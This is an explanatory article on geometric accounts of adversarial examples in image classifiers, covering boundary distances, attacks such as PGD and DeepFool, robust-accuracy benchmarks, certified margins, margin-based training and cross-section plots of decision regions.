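# Geometric theories of adversarial robustness in image classifiers and how they are tested with visualisation

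## Adversarial examples and distances in image space

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, while a person sees little or no difference from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and made one from every image they tried, for every network they studied.

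A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each class. Geometric theories explain adversarial examples by where the borders between these regions run, how they bend, and how they lie relative to natural photographs. Researchers test these theories by measuring how far a photograph is from the nearest border and by drawing flat slices through the space.

### Images as points

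A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. When every number is scaled to run from 0 to 1, each image is a point in a cube with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, called image space. All-black and all-white images are at opposite corners of the cube, and a point picked at random from the inside looks like coloured static.

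The network computes one score per class from the coordinates of a point, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of images x for which f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i and f_j are the two classes' scores. The classifier's answer changes only on the part of this set where the two tied scores are higher than all the others, and this part is the decision boundary proper. The equation removes one degree of freedom, so in a space of 3,072 dimensions the boundary is a surface of 3,071 dimensions, which can be flat or creased, much like a sheet hanging in a three-dimensional room is a two-dimensional surface.

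### Measuring the size of a change

The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest change that moves it across the decision boundary. For a correctly classified image, this distance is also called the margin. It depends on the norm used to measure length, most often l2 or l-infinity. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single colour value. If three colour values change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the l-infinity norm is 0.04.

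The l-infinity and l2 norms nearly agree for vectors of three numbers, but for vectors of thousands they can rank changes in opposite orders. Suppose we shift each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The l-infinity norm of this change is about 0.031, and its l2 norm is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If we instead change only one colour value, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The second change is about thirty times larger than the first in the l-infinity norm but smaller in the l2 norm.

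Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the l-infinity norm gives a small change in one corner pixel the same size as that change in every pixel. They call the choice of this norm reasonable but arbitrary. For a sense of scale, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that two random points in a D-dimensional unit cube have an expected squared distance of D/6. For CIFAR-10 this is 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6, thirteen times the length of the 8/255 shift.

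### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is infeasible for a deep network, so researchers search for an approximate one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in the l2 norm, that would make the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping the image inside the cube. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss (its training error score) for the wrong label, and tuned the weight until the network predicted that label. On AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the changes averaged 0.0065 per colour value over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

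*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists projected gradient descent (PGD) among the milestone attacks. PGD searches for a misclassified image within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The attacker has full access to the network and computes the gradient of its loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value makes the correct answer less likely. PGD then changes the colour values by a small step in those directions. If the total change exceeds the limit or the image has left the cube, PGD projects the image back to the closest permitted point. In the l-infinity norm, this only requires clipping each colour value. The attack then computes a new gradient and steps again, typically for tens of steps.

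Adversarial training runs such an attack during training. For each batch of images, the attack produces altered versions that fool the current network, and the training step then adjusts the network to classify them correctly. Geometrically, this pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Every training step includes an attack of several steps, so the method requires a lot of computation, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies as the main obstacle to using it on larger networks and datasets.

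Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, which is ideally the share of test images for which no change within the permitted size produces a wrong answer. Nobody can search every permitted change, so in practice they report the share of images that stay correctly classified under the strongest attacks tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some of these use the network's gradients and others use only its outputs. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks that outsiders design against a particular network, and it reports the lowest figure as the "best known" robust accuracy.

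Distances to the decision boundary measured with attacks are upper bounds. Suppose an attack turns a correctly classified image x into a misclassified image x′. The classifier's scores change continuously, so the correct class loses its lead somewhere on the straight line from x to x′, and the boundary is no farther from x than x′ is. A better attack may find a closer crossing. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is also an upper bound, since a weak attack may fail on an image where a stronger one would succeed.

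Attacks sometimes overestimate robustness considerably. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy for a range of ImageNet networks under both PGD and AutoAttack, and one network drops from 48.4% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that damps small variations in the internal signals of an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that took account of the damping. An older defence on the same leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an image will make the network misclassify it. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has such a proof for 32.24% of test images and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those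 two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Where robustness stands

The table shows robust accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The permitted change in the l-infinity norm is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
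| CIFAR-10 | Standard network, no adversarial training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top RobustBench entry, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Top RobustBench entry, Xu and colleagues, as re-tested by Wang on 5,000 images | 78.5% | 58.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy of 62.12%, with 78.80% ordinary accuracy, for a network with MeanSparse added. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, and the CIFAR-10 case is a reason to treat it with some caution. Bunzel also notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

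These percentages also describe distances to the decision boundary. The boundary lies within 8/255 of every CIFAR-10 image that the standard network classifies correctly. The top robust network on the list misclassifies about 6% of test images, and it classifies another 20% correctly but an attack finds the boundary within 8/255 of them.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, though the size of the gap depends on the comparison. The best standard networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and their lead over robust networks is especially large on ImageNet. Some of that lead comes from better network designs. Bunzel compares each robust network with a standard one of the same or a similar design and finds that the robust one is less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

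### The paradox and the "pockets" answer

The standard network in the table classifies almost 95% of new photographs correctly, so the classes must be well separated in image space. Yet almost every photograph is very close to an image that the network puts in another class, so the classes also seem to meet everywhere. Tanay and Griffin call this apparent contradiction the adversarial examples paradox.

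In the first explanation, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, and suggested that the pockets are scattered so densely that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers (those that can be written as fractions). Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with a toy classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so every test case has an adversarial example next to it.

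The analogy shows that the paradox is not a contradiction, but it cannot describe a neural network literally. A network's scores vary continuously, so if the correct class leads by any amount at an image, it also leads throughout some small ball around that image, which therefore contains no pockets. The number line has no such safe intervals. For networks, "dense" has to mean something weaker, that nearly every image has a pocket within a short but positive distance.

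This weaker form of the hypothesis has some experimental support. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 grey-scale pixels. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change overall, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the digits. Misclassified images are evidently close to the original images but hard to reach by adding random noise.

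But a continuous boundary would produce nearly the same result. The adversarial change has a total length of 0.065 × √784, or about 1.8. The noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 2.8, but this is spread over 784 directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one of them. Such noise would almost never cross a flat boundary 1.8 away. Tanay and Griffin argue more generally that in high dimensions a random step is unlikely to head towards the boundary, even when the boundary is near. Insensitivity to noise therefore gives little reason to prefer pockets to a continuous boundary. Telling them apart requires measurements in many directions around the same image, and the measurements by Paiton and colleagues support a continuous boundary.

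Tanay and Griffin mainly object that the hypothesis lacks a mechanism. Szegedy and colleagues attributed the pockets to the high non-linearity of deep networks, but didn't explain why training should produce such a strange rule. In their own experiments, digits altered to fool the network above, which has 200 units in each hidden layer, also fooled a separately trained network with 100 units 20.3% of the time, although noise of 0.1 per pixel never did. This overlap also needs explaining, because two networks should not share so many pockets if the pockets were accidents of a particular training run.

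### The data manifold

Most later theories also consider where natural images lie within the cube. Photographs occupy a tiny part of image space, and the differences among photographs of, say, cats come largely from a limited number of factors such as pose, lighting and fur colour. Many researchers therefore assume that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved, low-dimensional set called the data manifold. A change that follows the manifold (on-manifold) turns one plausible photograph into another, while a change that leaves it (off-manifold) adds patterns that photographs do not contain. The codimension is the number of dimensions of image space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. Training images constrain the decision boundary mainly in the regions where they lie.

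Researchers can only estimate how thin the manifold is, because they have only a finite sample of photographs. One estimate of effective dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the sample along its principal axes (perpendicular directions ordered by how far the data spread along them). If the data spread equally along k axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is k. If they spread along three axes with variances 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because most of the variance lies along one axis. The two-nearest-neighbour method uses the distances from each photograph to its two closest neighbours to estimate the number of independent coordinates needed to move around the set, even if the set is curved.

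Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of the set of natural images in a single CIFAR-10 class at about 10 using the participation ratio and about 20 using a nearest-neighbour method. For ImageNet classes, they estimate roughly 20 out of 150,528 dimensions. Both methods can underestimate the dimension. A set that needs 20 coordinates cannot fit inside a flat 10-dimensional space, so if the nearest-neighbour estimate is right, the participation ratio must be missing real but faint variation. The nearest-neighbour estimate is itself too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Even if the true dimension were ten times the larger estimate, a CIFAR-10 class would still have a codimension of more than 2,800.

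## Boundary distance and margin

The boundary distance has an exact formula only when the boundary is flat. Estimates for deep networks start from the flat case and must also account for scores that change faster in some places than in others.

### The flat case

Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let g(x) = w·x + b be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. Here w is a list of weights, one for each colour value, and b is a constant. The boundary is the set of images where g(x) = 0. Adding a change r to the image changes g by w·r, which is never larger than ‖w‖ ‖r‖, where ‖·‖ is the l2 norm. Bringing g to zero therefore takes a change of length at least

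|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The change r = −g(x)w / ‖w‖² moves x straight to the boundary, parallel to w. Its length, |g(x)| / ‖w‖, is the boundary distance. For an "image" of two numbers, x = (3, 4), with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the boundary distance is 20 / 5 = 4.

In the l-infinity norm, the most effective change shifts every colour value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. A shift of size t lowers g by t times the sum of the absolute weights. The l-infinity distance is therefore |g(x)| divided by that sum, or 20/7 ≈ 2.9 in the example.

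### The first-order estimate and DeepFool

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w. Suppose the network assigns class c to an image x, and let g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be its score margin over another class j. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary with class j is g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖, and the estimate for the image is the smallest of these ratios. The gradient changes between x and the boundary, so the estimate can be too large or too small.

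*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an attack by repeating it. The attack computes the ratio for every other class, picks the class with the smallest ratio, and moves the image to where the boundary with that class would be if the scores were linear. It then recomputes the scores and gradients there and moves again, until the label changes. For two classes, this iteration is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. The steps tend to converge on the boundary without crossing it, so the attack lengthens the total change by 2% at the end. The procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the shortest change, so its result, like that of any attack, is an upper bound on the boundary distance.

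Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported these lengths as a fraction of the image's length. The average was 11% to 20% for two MNIST networks, 2.3% and 3.0% for two CIFAR-10 networks, and only 0.19% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. On the weaker CIFAR-10 network, the method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 3.9% and took more than seven seconds per image, compared with 0.22 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave 13%. This last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the step was the same size for every image and had to be large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Still, a crude attack can make the boundary look several times farther away than it is.

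### From score margins to guaranteed radii

A score margin depends on the scale of the network's scores, so a large margin does not mean that the boundary is far away. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the boundary where it was. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, and rescaling does not change this estimate because the gradient grows tenfold too. The estimate can still be far too large if the margin is nearly level around an image but falls sharply a short distance away, because the gradient at the image is then close to zero.

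A guarantee requires a limit on how steep the scores can be anywhere. A function g is L-Lipschitz if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of points. Here g(x) is the smallest of the score margins over the other classes. If each of those margins is L-Lipschitz, a change shorter than g(x)/L cannot bring any of them to zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, notes that the largest gradient norm of the score difference anywhere in the space provides such an L. The guarantee therefore divides the margin by this maximum, whereas the first-order estimate uses the gradient norm at the image.

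*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) applies the bound to the whole list of scores. If the list moves by at most L times the length of the change to the image, the difference between two scores can move by √2 times as much, since one may rise while the other falls. A score margin of √2·c·L therefore guarantees a radius of c. For example, if the score margin is 3 and L is 2, the guaranteed radius is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06. If an attack has succeeded with a change of length 1.5, the boundary distance is between 1.06 and 1.5. A better attack can narrow this range from above, or a tighter L from below.

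A useful L is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention layers is Lipschitz, so the existence of a constant means little. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives a simple, valid bound. For ten layers that can each double a distance, this gives an L of 1,024, even if no actual image undergoes the full doubling in every layer, and the guaranteed radius is then tiny. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances at all. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks such networks as one of the two best current methods for l2 guarantees, along with randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies.

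The guarantees remain modest. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026), a network from 2022 still has the best result at an l2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), with a guarantee for 49.0% of test images. It classifies 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. The new LipNeXt networks do better at smaller radii and on unaltered images. With extra training data and even larger networks, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising, but the share of images with a guarantee fell.

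### Why random noise rarely reaches a nearby boundary

For a flat boundary, we can calculate how much longer a random change must be than an adversarial one. Suppose the boundary is at distance d from an image, in a space of n dimensions. Let u be the direction of the shortest path to it, as an arrow of length one. Now restrict all changes to a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning every combination of m randomly chosen directions. Only the part of u that lies in the subspace helps. The squared components of u along any n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random subspace has no reason to favour any of them, so m axes carry about m/n of the total. The usable part of u therefore has length √(m/n). A step inside the subspace makes progress towards the boundary at no more than this fraction of the full rate, and the boundary appears to be at a distance of about

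d √(n/m).

With m = 1, the image can change only along one random line, and the factor is √n. That is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, though the factor varies a lot from line to line. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the rule for linear classifiers and extended it to boundaries that curve gently enough. They also tested it on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest successful change inside a random subspace, with m ranging from n down to 1% of n. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

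Because of the square root, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times longer than the shortest possible one, and on ImageNet a change of that size may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a non-random subspace, which contained only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized, and covered about one dimension in 228. The resulting faint overlay of text changed the network's answer while the photograph looked the same.

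### Errors in noise as a measure of distance

The same picture can turn a network's error rate on noisy images into an estimate of the boundary distance. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Along the single direction u, the noise moves the image by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The noisy image crosses a flat boundary at distance d when this amount exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

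d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with noise of 0.1 per colour value and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so a flat boundary would be about 0.23 away. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3, or 0.17, which is less than 0.23, so the low error rate is unsurprising. On CIFAR-10, its typical length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary. A network with a flat boundary only 0.23 from an image can therefore still classify 99% of such heavily disturbed versions correctly.

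To test this picture on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors around each test image and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For standard networks and networks trained on noisy images, most images were close to the flat-boundary line, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the line the most, with its boundary farther away than the noise errors implied. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect from errors in noise. These measurements add to the case against "pockets".

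The relation has limits. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which an attack targeting the class found an error. But an attack free to choose any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so an estimate based on one class can miss a much closer boundary with another. The relation also failed for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small adversarial changes better than a standard network but did no better in noise.

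However, noise tests are useful for catching false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences made the gradients vanish, so attacks that follow gradients failed even though the boundary was still close to the images. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test, which needs no gradients, would have revealed the problem from the start.

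Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, bound the chance that random sampling finds an adversarial example. If a flat boundary is at distance ε from an image and a random change is drawn from a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the ball's radius is five times the boundary distance, and about 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times.

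Sutton and colleagues experimented with small networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 classes. An attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test images, and for each of these images the researchers tried 2,000 random changes. The table gives the share of images on which at least one random change caused an error.

| Radius of the ball, relative to the attack's change | CIFAR-10 test images with at least one error |
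|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

All three figures are much higher than Sutton and colleagues' formula allows, although they stress how low the first two are. At ten times the distance, 2,000 draws should produce an error on at most about 0.02% of images, but they did so on 41%. One possible reason is that the attack did not find the shortest change. If a flat boundary were at 0.63 of the distance the attack reported, 2,000 draws would produce at least one error about 40% of the time. The other possible reason is that the boundary bends towards the image farther out. The table is consistent with both, and in either case a flat boundary at the attack's distance is only a rough description. On ImageNet, where n is almost fifty times larger, a ball of ten times the attack's length produced errors on only 2.5% of vulnerable images for one network and 1.4%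 for another.

Because such errors are so rare, training on noisy images does little to move the boundary away. With noise of 0.1 per colour value, a flat boundary at 0.5 causes one error in about 3.5 million noisy copies, so training almost never produces a mistake to correct. Stronger noise would reach more distant boundaries, but it also obscures the image. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 while barely reducing vulnerability to attack. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness, but a network trained with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly and only 77.5% of noisy test images.

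### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes were very close together, no classifier could have large margins. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked how close they are by finding, for every training image, the closest training image with a different label. A boundary halfway between the two closest images of different classes would leave each a margin of half the distance between them.

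| Dataset | Usual attack size (l-infinity) | Smallest separation | Half the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, half the separation is 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The SVHN figure excludes three images, two of which are copies of the same picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet contained a few similar cases.

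Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and assigns the image to the closest class. An image in a class is at distance zero from that class and at least 2r from every other. A change shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its classification stays the same. Divided by r, these distances form a Lipschitz function with constant 1/r, which connects the result to the guaranteed radii above.

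This classifier's weakness is that it requires every possible image of each class, including those nobody has photographed yet. With a finite training set, a new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues found that test images were at least 0.220 from training images of other CIFAR-10 classes, but this does not show how far they were from training images of their own class. The measurement does rule out class overlap in these datasets as an explanation for small margins, though it leaves open whether a network can learn the right boundary from the available images.

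Yang and colleagues suspected that the training methods were at fault. The most robust networks they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also traces the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and finds that the amount of training data matters a great deal. Theorems that limit the robustness of every possible classifier rely on different assumptions about how images are distributed.

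### Training for larger margins

Adversarial training uses a fixed distance, such as 8/255, for every image and does not directly maximise margins. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) showed that its effect depends on how this distance compares with the image's current margin. If the distance is smaller than the margin, training raises a lower bound on the margin. If the two are equal, training increases the margin itself. If the distance is larger, the worst point within it is already on the wrong side of the boundary, and training only raises an upper bound on the margin. The network can then become less wrong at that point while the boundary moves closer to the image.

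Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training uses a separate perturbation distance for each correctly classified image. It runs PGD to find a promising direction, then searches along it for the point where the predicted label changes. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the decision boundary away from the image, and MMA stops doing this once the margin reaches a chosen cap. Misclassified images get ordinary training.

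Ding and colleagues measured the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images throughout training. With ordinary adversarial training at a fixed distance of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05 at the end, while some others had margins above 2.5. With MMA, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%. So an average margin can hide a large group of images that the training has barely helped. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) still described it as unclear whether robust training methods enlarge the margin of each vulnerable image.

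The gain in robust accuracy was less impressive. These are the l-infinity results on CIFAR-10, under many PGD attacks and attacks borrowed from other networks:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacks of 8/255 | Attacks of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Adversarial training at 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
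| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA avoids the heavy loss of accuracy that comes with a large fixed distance. At 24/255, ordinary adversarial training performs about as well as guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead increased the distance gradually from zero to 24/255, the network reached 58.36% accuracy on unaltered images, as their analysis predicts. But TRADES, which balances separate terms for accuracy and robustness, was clearly better than MMA at 8/255 despite using a fixed distance, so choosing a distance for each image is evidently not the main requirement for robust training.

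### The cost of excessive margin

Some researchers argue that adversarial training makes certain margins too large. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it pushes the boundary unnecessarily far along certain adversarial directions, which reduces accuracy on unaltered images. For example, if the boundary moves far from the cat images in such a direction, some dog images may end up on the cat side. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

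Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy is helper-based adversarial training (HAT). As *HALO* (2025) describes it, if δ is the adversarial change for an image x, HAT adds a helper example at x + 2δ, twice as far in the same direction. The helper's label is the class a standard network predicts at x + δ, which is usually wrong. The robust network must therefore keep the original label at x + δ but switch to the helper's label by x + 2δ, which keeps the boundary between the two points. In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), a HAT network correctly classifies 86.12% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 51.75% under AutoAttack.

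Moving the decision boundary farther from training images can lower accuracy on unaltered images while adding little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, an adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10. In the second version, the training attacks grow to 10/255 partway through. Accuracy on unaltered images is 82.09% in the first version and 77.57% in the second, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 50.72% and 50.91%, respectively. *Robust Alignment* (2026) instead trains with smaller changes on images near the boundary.

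These results apply to particular training methods and network sizes, and they don't show that accuracy must fall as margins grow. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 network at the top of RobustBench has higher robust and ordinary accuracy than the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues. Much of the accuracy that robust networks lost in 2018 was therefore avoidable, as Yang and colleagues argued, although the best standard networks still have higher ordinary accuracy.

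## Drawing cross-sections of a classifier

A cross-section is a picture of a flat plane through image space, with each point coloured by the class the classifier assigns there. Within that plane, it shows which class lies beyond a boundary, how wide that class's region is, and what lies farther out, none of which can be read from the distance to the boundary alone. For CIFAR-10, the picture leaves out the other 3,070 dimensions, so what it shows depends heavily on the choice of plane.

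### The procedure

1. Choose a starting image x and two directions, a and b.
2. Make the directions perpendicular by subtracting from b its part along a, which is (a·b / a·a) a. Then scale both to length one.
3. Lay a grid over the plane. The grid point (i, j) is the image x + i·a + j·b.
4. Run the classifier on every grid point.
5. Colour each point by the winning class or by a score.

After the second step, the point (i, j) is √(i² + j²) from x in the l2 norm, so distances in the picture match distances in image space. Without that step, if the two directions were 60° apart, the point (1, 1) would be 1.73 from x, but the picture would show it at 1.41.

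The method takes little computation. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a grid of 41 by 41 points, which takes 1,681 runs of the network. The grid's spacing limits the detail. If 41 points cover the range from −2 to 2, they are 0.1 apart, and a region narrower than that can fall between them.

### Class, loss or score margin

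Colouring by class shows where the boundaries are but not how firmly the network holds its answer between them. One remedy is to plot the network's loss as a height above the plane. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, started with the loss and then replaced it with a decision function,

L(x) = Z_t(x) − max_{i≠t} Z_i(x),

where Z_i is the score of class i and t is the correct class. This is the score margin over the best rival, so the boundary of the correct class's region is the contour where L is zero.

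One criticism of the loss is that it has no explicit decision boundary. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the correct class ties with one of nine others and the rest are far behind, that probability is about 1/2 and the loss is about 0.69. If all ten classes tie, the loss is 2.30. Both points are on the decision boundary, so no single contour of the loss traces it. An image can even be classified correctly with a loss of 0.80, higher than at the two-way tie, if the correct class's logit is 2 above those of nine equal rivals.

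The loss also flattens out where the network is confident. In an example from Yu and colleagues, nine rival classes each score 1 while the correct class's score rises from 0 to 9. The loss drops from 3.23 to 0.37 as the score margin rises from −1 to 3, but only from 0.15 to almost nothing as the margin rises from 4 to 8. Large parts of a loss plot are therefore blank, even where the score margin is still changing steadily.

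The height of a score-margin plot depends on the scale of the network's scores, so only the zero contour is safe to compare between networks.

Yu and colleagues used loss plots to compare a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Under attacks of size 8/255, the networks had 0.0% and 44.71% accuracy respectively. Their loss surfaces looked alike when the axes were changes to the networks' weights. The surfaces differed when the axes were changes to the image, which was in a small, steep valley for the standard network and a wide one for the robust network. This is a good reason to draw such plots in image space. Yu and colleagues also describe robustness as highly correlated with the shape of the surface, which is a lot to conclude from a comparison of two networks.

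### Choosing the plane

The simplest choice is two random directions. These show how noise affects the classifier, which is usually very little. Yu and colleagues compared a plane of this kind with three planes that each used an attack's direction as one axis. The boundary was far from the image in the random plane, but in the other three it was within one brightness step of the image, on a scale of 255 steps. Goodfellow (2016) had already presented maps of adversarial and random cross-sections, made with David Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot, in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a lecture at Berkeley. The maps appeared under the heading that adversarial examples are not noise.

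Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's "church window" plots, named after the coloured panes of stained glass, combine the two kinds of direction. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) describes the horizontal axis as following the adversarial direction, often taken from the gradient of the loss, and the vertical axis as perpendicular to it. The vertical direction is otherwise typically random. If the boundary is flat and the horizontal axis is the shortest path to it, the boundary appears as a vertical line at its true distance, because moving along the vertical axis doesn't change the score margin. A small misclassified pocket would appear as an island. The plot therefore shows how far the misclassified region extends sideways, but only in one direction out of thousands.

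Researchers have chosen different directions for both axes. *DeepAdversaries*, which studies networks that classify galaxies, uses a change to a single pixel for one axis and noise for the other. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* averages the gradient over ten slightly noisy copies of the image to get the first axis. The second axis is the original gradient minus its component along the first.

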